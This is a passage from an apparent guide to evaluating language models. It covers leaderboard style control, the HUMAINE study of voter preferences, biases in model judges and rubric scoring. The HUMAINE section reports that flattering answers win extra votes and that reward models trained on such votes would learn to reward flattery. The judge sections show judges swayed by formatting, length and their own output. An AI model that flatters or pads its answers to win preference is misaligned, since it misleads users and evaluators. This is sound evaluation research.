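| Panel | Chose polished over plain, same content | Chose sound over damaged, same polish | Would choose plain and sound over polished and damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 78% | 88% | 67% |
| 3 | 76% | 55% | 28% |
| 4 | 51% | 53% | 52% |

With 100 votes, the margin of error near 50 per cent is about ten points, so Panel 1 shows no clear preference for polish. It also finds most of the damage. Panel 2 prefers polish but also finds damage when both versions look alike, so the evaluator can use it after equalising the formatting. Equal formatting wouldn't help Panel 3, which misses the damage even when the polish is the same, so the evaluator needs a fact-checker or different judges. Panel 4 isn't swayed by polish, but it may be guessing. An evaluator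 who ran only the first test would have thought Panel 4 was as good as Panel 1.

The last column estimates how often each panel would choose a plain, sound version over a polished, damaged one. Panel 2 favours polish by 78 to 22, or about 3.5 to 1, and sound content by 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1. Dividing 7.3 by 3.5 gives odds of about 2.1 to 1 for the plain, sound version, which is roughly 67 per cent. The same calculation gives 28 per cent for Panel 3, so that panel would choose the damaged version nearly three times in four. These estimates assume that the effects of polish and content are independent, which the evaluator can check by planting a few pairs of this kind in the test.

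A preference for the polished version can be justified, because its headings may help the manager find clause 14 sooner. The evaluator can check this by timing a few readers as they look for the clause in each version. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, so a high score in the second column is weaker evidence than a low one.

Even with every precaution, Panel 1 can show only which of two outputs better serves the use the evaluator described. It can't show whether the manager wanted either one. Adding "no output" as a candidate helps only if the judges know enough about her situation, for example that she signed the renewal yesterday.

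## Removing the effect of length, format and flattery from votes

Evaluators often work with existing votes, when it is too late to hide names or equalise formatting. They can still estimate how much surface features affected the votes and subtract that effect. *Style control* is a statistical adjustment that does this. It extends the formula that turns votes into rankings to estimate how a model would rank if its outputs matched its rivals' in surface features.

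### From votes to strengths

Many leaderboards use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model one number, its strength, and assumes that the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference between their strengths:

log(p / (1 − p)) = strength of A − strength of B

Here p is the chance that a voter picks A, p/(1 − p) is the odds, and the logarithm is the natural one. If A wins 60 per cent of its votes against B, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the log of 1.5 is 0.405, so A is 0.405 stronger than B. If B leads C by the same amount, A leads C by 0.81 and would be expected to win 69 per cent of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two.

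Real votes are never this consistent, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences in strength matter, so the evaluator can set one model's strength to any convenient value. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 converts them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 0.10 becomes about 17 points.

The formula also assumes a single ranking for all voters, so it would hide a split like the one between readers who prefer plain stories and those who prefer ornate ones.

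### Adding terms for style

Style control adds a term for each surface feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = strength of A − strength of B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …

Each z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's in one feature. Each coefficient g measures how much that feature sways voters, and the computer estimates it together with the strengths.

The best-known use is on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the features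 so that their coefficients could be compared.

Suppose A is 0.10 stronger than B, and its answer is half a unit longer on the rescaled measure. With a length coefficient of 0.25, the extra length adds 0.125, for a total of 0.225, which gives A 55.6 per cent of the votes. Setting the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, leaves 0.10 and a win rate of 52.5 per cent, so more than half of A's lead came from length.

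A coefficient of 0.25 is close to the one that LMSYS found:

| Feature | All four in the formula | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If two models were equally strong, the one whose answers were longer by one unit would win 56.2 per cent of the votes, and the one whose answers had one extra unit of lists would win 50.8 per cent. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. An evaluator who corrected for formatting alone would therefore attribute much of the effect of length to lists.

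The correction moved several models a long way. These are their places before and after it, with ties:

| Model | All requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small versions of larger models, once shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much of that standing depended on presentation. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

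In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the controls. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each chatbot's replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.043 for a negative one and −0.004 for emoji. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

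Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54 per cent of the time. LMArena thinks the negative answers probably won because some users had asked for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me", and got what they wanted.

Tone is a poor measure of flattery, because an answer can be cheerful and honest, or soberly tell a user that a bad business plan is excellent.

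The same correction works when a model casts the votes. AlpacaEval, the test on which Hu and colleagues tried out length matching, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression to these verdicts with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request, then set the length term to zero. Before the correction, the baseline model scored 22.9 per cent when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to be detailed. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this is only modest support for the method because Arena did not yet correct for length itself.

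### What Arena does now

Arena still ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula and style control, according to its *FAQ*. In April 2026 it released the history of its leaderboards, which includes text, image, search and document rankings with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to the formula without style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there.

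The changelog also shows how easily Arena can add terms to the formula. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes that it collects by turning some one-to-one chats into contests. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias.

In July 2026, Arena addressed factual errors directly. Arena argues that it is reasonable to reward style, because a chatbot has to communicate well, but that style is a problem when it hides mistakes. Its software splits answers into separate claims, and search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. When two answers are compared, the one with the higher average likelihood wins. An optional version of the ranking gives these results a weight of 25 per cent and human votes 75 per cent.

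In ordinary chats, 87 per cent of the claims were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate, so the audit adds information that the votes lack. But it covers only claims that someone can check on the web, which excludes claims about clause 14 of a private contract. It also counts all claims equally. An answer with nine true statements about the supplier and a false one about the price rise would score 90 per cent, even though the false one makes the answer unusable.

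### Flattery in 50,769 votes

*The State of HUMAINE*, from the research site Prolific, measures flattery, which the style terms and the audit do not. In the project, which ran to June 2026, each participant talked to two unnamed models about whatever they liked, then compared them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and chose an overall winner. The data cover 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes by 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States.

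A language model scored the conversations for features such as sycophancy, verbosity and *substance*, meaning how far the answers achieved the user's goal. Prolific then estimated an odds ratio for each feature, which is the factor by which the odds of winning multiply when one side's lead on that feature grows by one standard deviation. In the formula above, this is e raised to the power g. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 1.28 turns an even contest into odds of 1.28 to 1, or a 56 per cent chance of winning.

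| Feature | All votes pooled | Within models | Win rate from an even start, within models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

For the within-model figures, Prolific added a Bradley–Terry strength for every model to avoid crediting a feature merely because it is common among the models that win. The more flattering answer still won slightly more often, and holding substance constant did not change this. On the log scale, flattery had a little under half the effect of substance, so about two standard deviations of extra flattery could make up for being one standard deviation behind on substance.

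Prolific attributes about 60 per cent of the pooled effect of flattery to differences between models, specifically to weak models that happen to flatter. That explanation seems backwards. Weak models lose more often, so if they flattered most, pooling would make flattery look less effective. Pooling would inflate the effect only if stronger models scored higher for sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the flatterers are near the bottom of its ranking. Neither possibility affects the within-model figure of 1.12.

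Voters also slightly favoured unjustified confidence. The answer whose confidence better matched the evidence lost a little more often than it won (0.91). Features that Prolific counts as merits had larger effects, including engagement (1.31) and attention to the user's situation (1.21).

To compare these influences more directly, Prolific counted wins by the more effective answer when it was neither longer nor more flattering, and wins by the less effective answer when it was longer or more flattering. The first kind was 2.49 times as common. Voters choosing at random between a plain, effective answer and a padded, weaker one would produce equal numbers of each kind, so these voters did notice something about the content.

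The ratio leaves out most of the votes because they can't be used to separate the influence of substance from that of surface, for example when the more effective answer was also the more flattering one. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface rose from 6.6 per cent in mid-2025 towards 9 per cent in 2026, while the lead of substance wins over surface wins shrank from about 10 percentage points to about 6. If these are shares of the same votes, the two kinds of win together made up about a quarter of the total by 2026, and the ratio had fallen to roughly 15 to 9, or 1.7 to 1. Prolific attributes the decline to models becoming more evenly matched, which leaves more contests to be decided on surface.

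### What the scores could not predict

Prolific also tried to predict individual votes from everything it had measured. Its best methods were right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Prediction was easy when one answer was clearly better and hard when the scores were close.

Several attempts to improve the predictions failed. A language model that read both conversations and picked a winner changed the accuracy by about one percentage point, even when given the participant's past reasoning. Prolific then had a model study some of the choices and explain them. The explanations suggested new features, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation, but they sounded convincing only because the model had been shown the winners. When Prolific scored those features again with the winners hidden, they made the predictions 1.4 points worse.

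The missing third could be taste that nobody has learned to measure, or people changing their minds from day to day. Prolific says it needs to show the same people the same comparisons twice to find out, and hasn't done so yet.

Prolific does offer one piece of supporting evidence for the ceiling. A single underlying factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variation in participants' five ratings, and Prolific thinks the match with 66 per cent is probably no coincidence. It may well be a coincidence, because the 65 per cent measures how closely a person's ratings follow one another, on a scale that starts from zero, while the 66 per cent measures how often a prediction is right, and guessing alone would give 50 per cent.

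Knowing more about the voters didn't help predict which answer they would choose, but it did show differences in how they decide. In about 42 per cent of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the winner. In 41 per cent, some favoured it and the rest were ties. In the other 17 per cent, the participant chose an answer they had rated worse than the other on at least one count. People tended to repeat the same pattern, while age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. Asked on a five-point scale how likely they were to use the winner again, participants averaged 4.52 when nearly all their ratings favoured it and 4.27 when they had rated it worse on at least one count, but a Bradley–Terry ranking counts either vote as one win.

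### A ranking without the surface

Prolific's experimental "taste board" re-ranks the models after removing the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence. The adjusted ranking correlates at 0.99 with the ordinary one and has the same top four models, so flattery had little effect on which of these models ranked highest.

Models can still change rank when the correlation is 0.99. If this is a rank correlation, it is compatible with a typical shift of about two places among 51 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth. A buyer choosing between those two by rank would pick a different model depending on the board, though Prolific warns against reading the shifts too precisely.

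The correlation also can't show whether models flatter too much. If every model became equally more flattering, the effect would cancel out in each contest and neither leaderboard would change. Prolific is mainly concerned about training, because a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the bonus for flattery.

### Does length win or lose?

LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.28. That is as large as the effect of substance in HUMAINE, where longer responses did slightly worse.

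Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) agrees with LMSYS. Scale AI's chat application sometimes shows a user two answers, one from the model they are talking to and one from a rival. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. When Scale AI corrected for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote very long answers, fell from first place to fourth. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could be responsible.

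Tastes may have changed between 2024 and 2026, and newer models may write so much that more words no longer help. But Scale AI published in September 2025, and HUMAINE's data go back to at least the middle of that year, so the difference in dates can't be the whole explanation. The kind of conversation may also matter. An Arena user can vote after a single answer, whereas HUMAINE's participants talked to both models, so a wordy one gave them more to read at every turn, and some complained of "walls of text".

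Differences in statistical controls explain little of the disagreement between the two studies over length. Scale AI's 67 per cent is a raw figure and could partly reflect better models writing longer answers, but longer answers also did better in its adjusted results. In HUMAINE, longer answers did slightly worse both before and after adjusting for model strength.

The best explanation is that the studies measured different things. LMSYS and Scale AI counted tokens, whereas Prolific describes its surface scores as a language model's judgements. Only about 15 per cent of HUMAINE's winners were the wordier answer. If the scores had been token counts, that share should have been near half, because one answer is nearly always longer and the odds ratio was close to 1. The model must have scored most pairs as equally wordy. It was probably scoring padding rather than length, because its verbosity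 score had almost no correlation with substance (−0.02), and a complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one.

Both findings can be true if people reward the information that long answers tend to carry and mildly dislike words that carry none. Hu and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4 as the judge. Prolific could test this explanation by rerunning its analysis with token counts, but outsiders can't because the conversations aren't public.

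### When style is part of the quality

An evaluator who adjusts votes for token count removes credit for useful information as well as for padding. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps makes an answer both longer and better, and the adjustment may treat the improvement as an effect of length.

In the earlier example, the length term added 0.125 to A's lead. Suppose half of that came from useful explanation and half from padding. The evaluator should then remove only the half due to padding, 0.0625, which leaves A with 54.1 per cent of the votes, compared with 52.5 per cent after the full correction. The evaluator can't tell from the votes what the actual split is.

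Adjusting votes for formatting and tone has the same problem, because it also removes credit for a useful list or for an insult that the user asked for.

Style control can also correct too little. Like length matching, it gives Answer B no credit for being short, so the adjusted figure may still overrate Answer A for a manager with five minutes.

Another weakness is that the same coefficient applies to every model and every request. A model whose extra words are mostly useful gets the same penalty for them as a model that pads its answers, and length counts against a bedtime story as much as against the answer to a yes-or-no question. With enough votes, an evaluator can estimate separate coefficients for different kinds of request, and Arena's experience with search suggests that this is worth doing.

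All these coefficients come from votes on whatever the models happened to write, so they may reflect other differences between the answers. LMSYS called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. The planted pairs described earlier are a small trial of this kind. If a panel picks the polished version over an otherwise identical plain one 56 times in 100, the effect of the polish is log(56/44), or 0.24. But 100 votes give only a rough estimate. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point takes around 9,600 votes, which a large site could collect easily but most evaluators could not.

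It makes sense to publish rankings both with and without style control, and to use the gap between them to decide which models' answers to read. When a model falls from sixth place to eighteenth, as Grok-2 mini did, someone should read a sample of its winning answers to see whether the extra length helped the people who asked. A model whose rank doesn't change needs less of this checking, though its answers may still mislead in ways that style control can't correct for, such as an invented clause in an answer of average length.

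### Who scored the substance

HUMAINE's more encouraging results depend on a substance score produced by a language model. If that model scores fluent, well-organised answers as effective when they aren't, some of the "substance" that voters rewarded was polish, and some answers won on substance only because they were polished. If the model's input also included users' replies, a message such as "Perfect, thanks" may have revealed which answer had achieved the goal.

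Prolific scored features other than the four that participants rated, so its analysis doesn't use people's ratings to explain their own votes. This doesn't help if the judge and the voters are misled by the same things.

Prolific also has a commercial interest in its finding that "the crowd has more taste than the field assumes", because it sells human evaluation. But it also published the 66 per cent ceiling and the reward for flattery, which are less helpful to its business. Arena has a comparable interest because it sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. However, LMSYS released the votes, style measurements and code behind the 2024 analysis, so anyone could recalculate the coefficients.

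Prolific could settle much of the doubt without publishing any private conversations. It could have competent people score a few hundred of them for substance, without seeing the votes or the judge's scores, and then repeat the analysis with the human scores. It could also give the judge a plain answer and a padded version with the same content. If the padded version scores higher for substance, the figures of 1.28 and 2.5 to 1 overstate how well the voters judged.

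## Testing a language model before using it as a judge

Prolific used a language model to score the substance of conversations, and many evaluators go further and let a model pick the winner. In both cases, someone should first check the model's verdicts against those of people with good judgement. The check has four steps:

1. Ask at least two trusted people to compare each of a few hundred pairs of outputs, of the kind the model will later judge. Use some of the pairs to adjust the model's instructions and keep the rest for the test.
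2. Show the model each pair twice, once in each order. If its choice changes, record a tie.
3. Compare the model's agreement with the people to the agreement that guessing would produce, and to the people's agreement with one another.
4. Run the planted-pair test described for human panels, using restyled copies with the same content and damaged copies in the same style.

### Order and agreement

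Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 verdicts from four older families of downloadable models. When they swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs, and Gemma 2 did so in 78.8 per cent. Random wavering alone can't explain rates above a half, so the order of the answers must be affecting the verdicts. If a judge picks one answer with probability p whatever the order, two independent verdicts will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half.

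By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that the order of the answers had almost no effect on five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. But it tested this on pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. A judge that calls identical answers a tie may still favour the first of two different answers.

Agreement with people is easiest to interpret when the question is narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people decide whether 90 model responses broke a particular rule, with two people reading each response. On this question, a model judge was nearly as good as another person. It agreed with the people 86.7 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.71 and 0.76, implying that chance alone would produce about 54 per cent agreement.

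Similar kappas can also make a judge look reasonable on a hard question when it often misses the cases on which people agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorted models' replies to users who disagreed with them. On a four-way question about what happened to the model's original claim, the judge's kappa with a person was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. Where the two people agreed, however, the judge matched them only 44.9 per cent of the time, rising to 85.2 per cent when the four categories were reduced to keeping or dropping the claim. An evaluator should therefore look separately at the cases on which people agree, since a good judge ought to get those right.

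How often people agree with each other also sets a realistic target for the judge. If two people agree on 70 per cent of pairs, and each independently reaches the right verdict with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.70, so q is about 0.82. Even a perfect judge would therefore match either person only about 82 per cent of the time, and a judge that matched one of them 73 per cent of the time would do so slightly more often than the other person does.

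### How well models judge writing

Judges do much worse when neither text contains an obvious mistake. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. They kept a pair if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text and the scores were at least one point apart on a four-point scale.

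Fourteen model judges from 2025 agreed with the annotators on 53.9 per cent of pairs on average, and four standard reward models on 52.7 per cent. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring averaged about 65 per cent across English and Chinese. The best of the three scored 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50 and 63 per cent. The paper's summary presents the 81.8 per cent as the result for the whole type.

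The judges' scores also varied a good deal. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7 per cent in English, well above chance for 1,200 pairs, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 per cent. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges did worse than guessing. The percentages imply that there were only about 23 pairs of scripts, so a few unusual pairs could explain this result, but the judges may also have liked something that the annotators disliked.

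*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts. In each pair, the story with clearly more upvotes counted as the better one, even though it was posted later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge, picked that story 73 per cent of the time. Models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78 per cent.

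Teaching a trained model to explain its judgement before giving it lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent, which seems to contradict the result for reasoning reward models. The explanations it was trained on came from GPT-4.1, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's taste along with its reasoning. Reasoning models also had no consistent advantage among the 14 untrained judges in WritingPreferenceBench, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that reasoning helps.

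Upvotes measure popularity on one forum, and skill at predicting them may not carry over to model-written stories. Fein and colleagues generated 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts and had a trained model pick the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the story it picked as best to the one it picked as worst only 56.4 per cent of the time.

The Writing Quality benchmark relies mostly on experts. In Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, it combines 4,729 judgements from five datasets. The paper also introduces a reward model trained on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and the versions that professional writers made by editing them, with each edited version counted as better. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

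| Judge | Overall | Human against AI text | AI drafts and expert edits | Two human writers | Crowd votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 74.3 | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 |
| AI-text detector | 65.0 | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 |

GPT-4o chose the AI text in more than nine out of ten pairs where the experts preferred the human one. The detector got all of those pairs right without assessing quality, so a high score there may only mean that a judge can recognise AI writing. The trained model's lead over o3 comes from those pairs and from the expert edits, which resemble its training data. On the other three datasets, including one of long stories that is not in the table, o3 averaged 70.8 per cent and the trained model 66.3.

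A judge can agree with people on which of two outputs is better and still score both too generously. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had 115 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate 100 human stories and 100 stories by five recent models, without saying who wrote them. For creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 and the model stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every model story a 5, so its scores couldn't be used to rank the model stories. Its scores for surprise on the human stories had almost no correlation with people's (0.01).

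The human ratings also need caution. Each story received only about 2.2 ratings, and 105 of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers who could choose to read in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was comparing model-written prose with model-translated prose, which may have hidden differences in style.

### The same content in another style

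Soumik measured formatting bias with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists or bold type. To measure length bias, he used pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so zero means no preference.

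| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The largest effect of position was 0.04. Swapping the order of the answers, the usual precaution, doesn't correct a bias towards formatting, because the bold type stays with the same answer. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97 per cent for every model judge except GPT-4o. The length scores are based on 50 pairs, so Claude's slight preference for short answers may be due to chance. All five models nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so they didn't simply ignore content.

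Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built SciStyleBench from 600 research ideas, each in 15 versions. Some versions kept the idea but made it wordier, grander or more confident. Others removed its substance, added a logical flaw or added useful detail. On average, four general-purpose judges scored the version with better content higher only 50 per cent of the time. They did so 55 per cent of the time when the better version was plain and the worse one was full of hype. Ties counted as failures, so these figures are not quite comparable with guessing.

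Restyling also changed 15.9 per cent of the top 30 ideas, which would have altered a shortlist. Some of this may be reasonable, because the judges' marks for clarity moved the most, and style can affect clarity. Human checkers found that about 93 per cent of the restyled versions kept the substance.

A judge whose scores barely change with style may be just as insensitive to content. When Ji and colleagues supplied background papers from the same field, restyling moved the scores of OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, by only 0.08 points, compared with an average of 0.57 for the general-purpose judges. But OpenReviewer gave nearly everything the same score, so it never scored the better content higher. Asking judges to consider the influence of style before scoring made little difference on average.

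### Why judges favour some texts

A model used as a judge may favour its own output, a bias researchers call self-preference. It may give higher scores to phrasing it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Or it may reward qualities that are easy to spot, such as detail and tidy structure, and miss harder ones, such as surprise.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence of self-preference. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4 per cent of its rivals', but the judges as a group also ranked it first, so counting wins would have exaggerated its bias. Ansari and colleagues instead compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

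All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about as large without a rubric, and showing the models' names reduced it slightly.

This need not be favouritism, because a model that believes a wrong dose is right will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on questions where the judge's own answer had been wrong or inferior. They replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model and checked whether the judge still voted for the poor answer. On average, votes for the replacement accounted for about 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference, though about half remained for Gemma 2 9B on one dataset.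 Most of the models tested were old and small. Ansari's study can't yet separate favouritism from shared mistakes, because the doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers.

Pass-or-fail criteria don't solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97 per cent of the time overall, but it was 20 times as likely to approve its own failures as those of unrelated models. Here too, a model that misreads a task when writing the program may misread it the same way when checking it.

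Judges seem to favour answers from their own model family partly because the phrasing is familiar. In Awuni's study, no judge was given its own answers, yet judges supported their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more than other judges did. Those answers were also about twice as predictable, token by token, to judges in the same family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 per cent, although this correlation doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect.

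*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own choices when none of the wording is theirs. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same 200 ready-made sentences, then rated the selections. Each model's taste was still recognisable in what it chose. After adjusting for quality and strictness, and excluding two judges whose scores hardly varied, the researchers found no overall preference for a model's own selections, which fits the idea that judges respond to phrasing. However, telling a judge that a selection was its own rather than another model's raised the score by 0.29 to 0.57 points out of seven, whether or not the label was true.

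Tutone's results suggest that Llama rewarded qualities that are easy to spot. No Llama model wrote any of the stories, so strict self-preference can't explain the perfect marks Llama gave. Its creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with surprise, whereas people's creativity scores were strongly linked to novelty, originality and surprise. Ansari's judges similarly favoured longer answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, slightly more than the average self-preference.

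An evaluator can look for the cause of a verdict by changing one thing at a time. If the verdict changes when a model from another family does the judging, the first judge's own habits or mistakes are probably involved. If it changes when someone rewords both outputs in the same voice, phrasing matters. If removing the headings is enough to change it, the problem is formatting.

### What model judges are good for

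The best argument for model judges is their price. In Soumik's most accurate set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned through five criteria, judging each pair in both orders. It matched people's verdicts on 71 per cent of 400 pairs, at about $0.001 a pair. A thousand verdicts would cost about $1 at that rate, compared with $7,500 at the rate paid to expert writers in the study of literary imitations, which was $7.50 a pair. Claude Sonnet 4 cost 15 times as much as Flash and did no better.

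Model judges can also be consistent. When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria from the instructions, the judges kept the same order for 91.5 per cent of pairs. But a consistent judge also repeats its biases, so collecting more of its verdicts won't average them out. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

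Training on expert judgements can bring larger gains. Chakrabarty and colleagues had their reward model choose the best of up to 20 edits of an AI draft, and nine professional writers ranked its choice against a random edit and the original draft. With 1 the best rank, the model's choice averaged 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 55 per cent of the time when their scores were within half a point, and 80 per cent of the time when the gap exceeded three points. An evaluator could use such a model to choose between texts with widely different scores and ask people to judge the close cases.

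Ji and colleagues trained a small model to identify an idea's style and warn the judge about it. With these warnings, the judge ranked plain, strong ideas above weak, hyped ones 90 per cent of the time, up from 55.

### When a judge is good enough

A judge's random mistakes matter less than its systematic ones. Suppose competent people prefer version P of a system to version Q in 60 per cent of pairs. A judge that is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever version is better, will choose P in 54 per cent of pairs (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). P's lead is smaller, but a few thousand verdicts would be enough to detect it.

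Now suppose Q uses more lists and bold type, and the judge is right 92.5 per cent of the time when Q is better but only 55 per cent of the time when P is better. Its overall accuracy is still 70 per cent, but it chooses P in only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 36 per cent of pairs, even though P is better in 60 per cent. Collecting more verdicts would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong winner.

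How good a judge has to be therefore depends on what its verdicts will decide:

| Use | What the judge should pass first |
|---|---|
| Flagging outputs for a person to check | It catches most planted damage, and people find few serious faults in a sample of what it let through |
| Comparing two versions of a system on average | It clearly beats guessing on similar pairs, and restyling doesn't tilt its verdicts towards either version |
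| Ranking models from several companies | It passes the test for comparing versions, and the ranking holds with judges from other families |
| Accepting or rejecting a single output | It agrees with trusted people as often as they agree with one another, rarely contradicts them when they are unanimous, and catches planted damage |

The EUDAIMONIA judge comes close to the level of agreement needed for single decisions, at least about whether a response breaks a rule. A judge that scores 54 per cent on creative writing shouldn't choose between two stories, though a newer model may do better and would need its own test. The evaluator should also repeat the test after changing the instructions or the background material. When Ji and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 relevant papers alongside each idea, the share of comparisons in which it scored the better content higher fell from 76 to 40 per cent.

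## Writing a rubric that rewards judgement and not coverage

Even a reliable model judge will pick the wrong answer if it follows a bad rubric. If the rubric for the supplier contract is a list of topics, a judge that applies it correctly will still score Answer A far above Answer B.

### How easy criteria make up for the one that matters

The usual way to turn a rubric into a score is a weighted sum, as Shan and Shao explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge gives it a mark s, typically 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1:

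score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

With equal weights, this is simply coverage.

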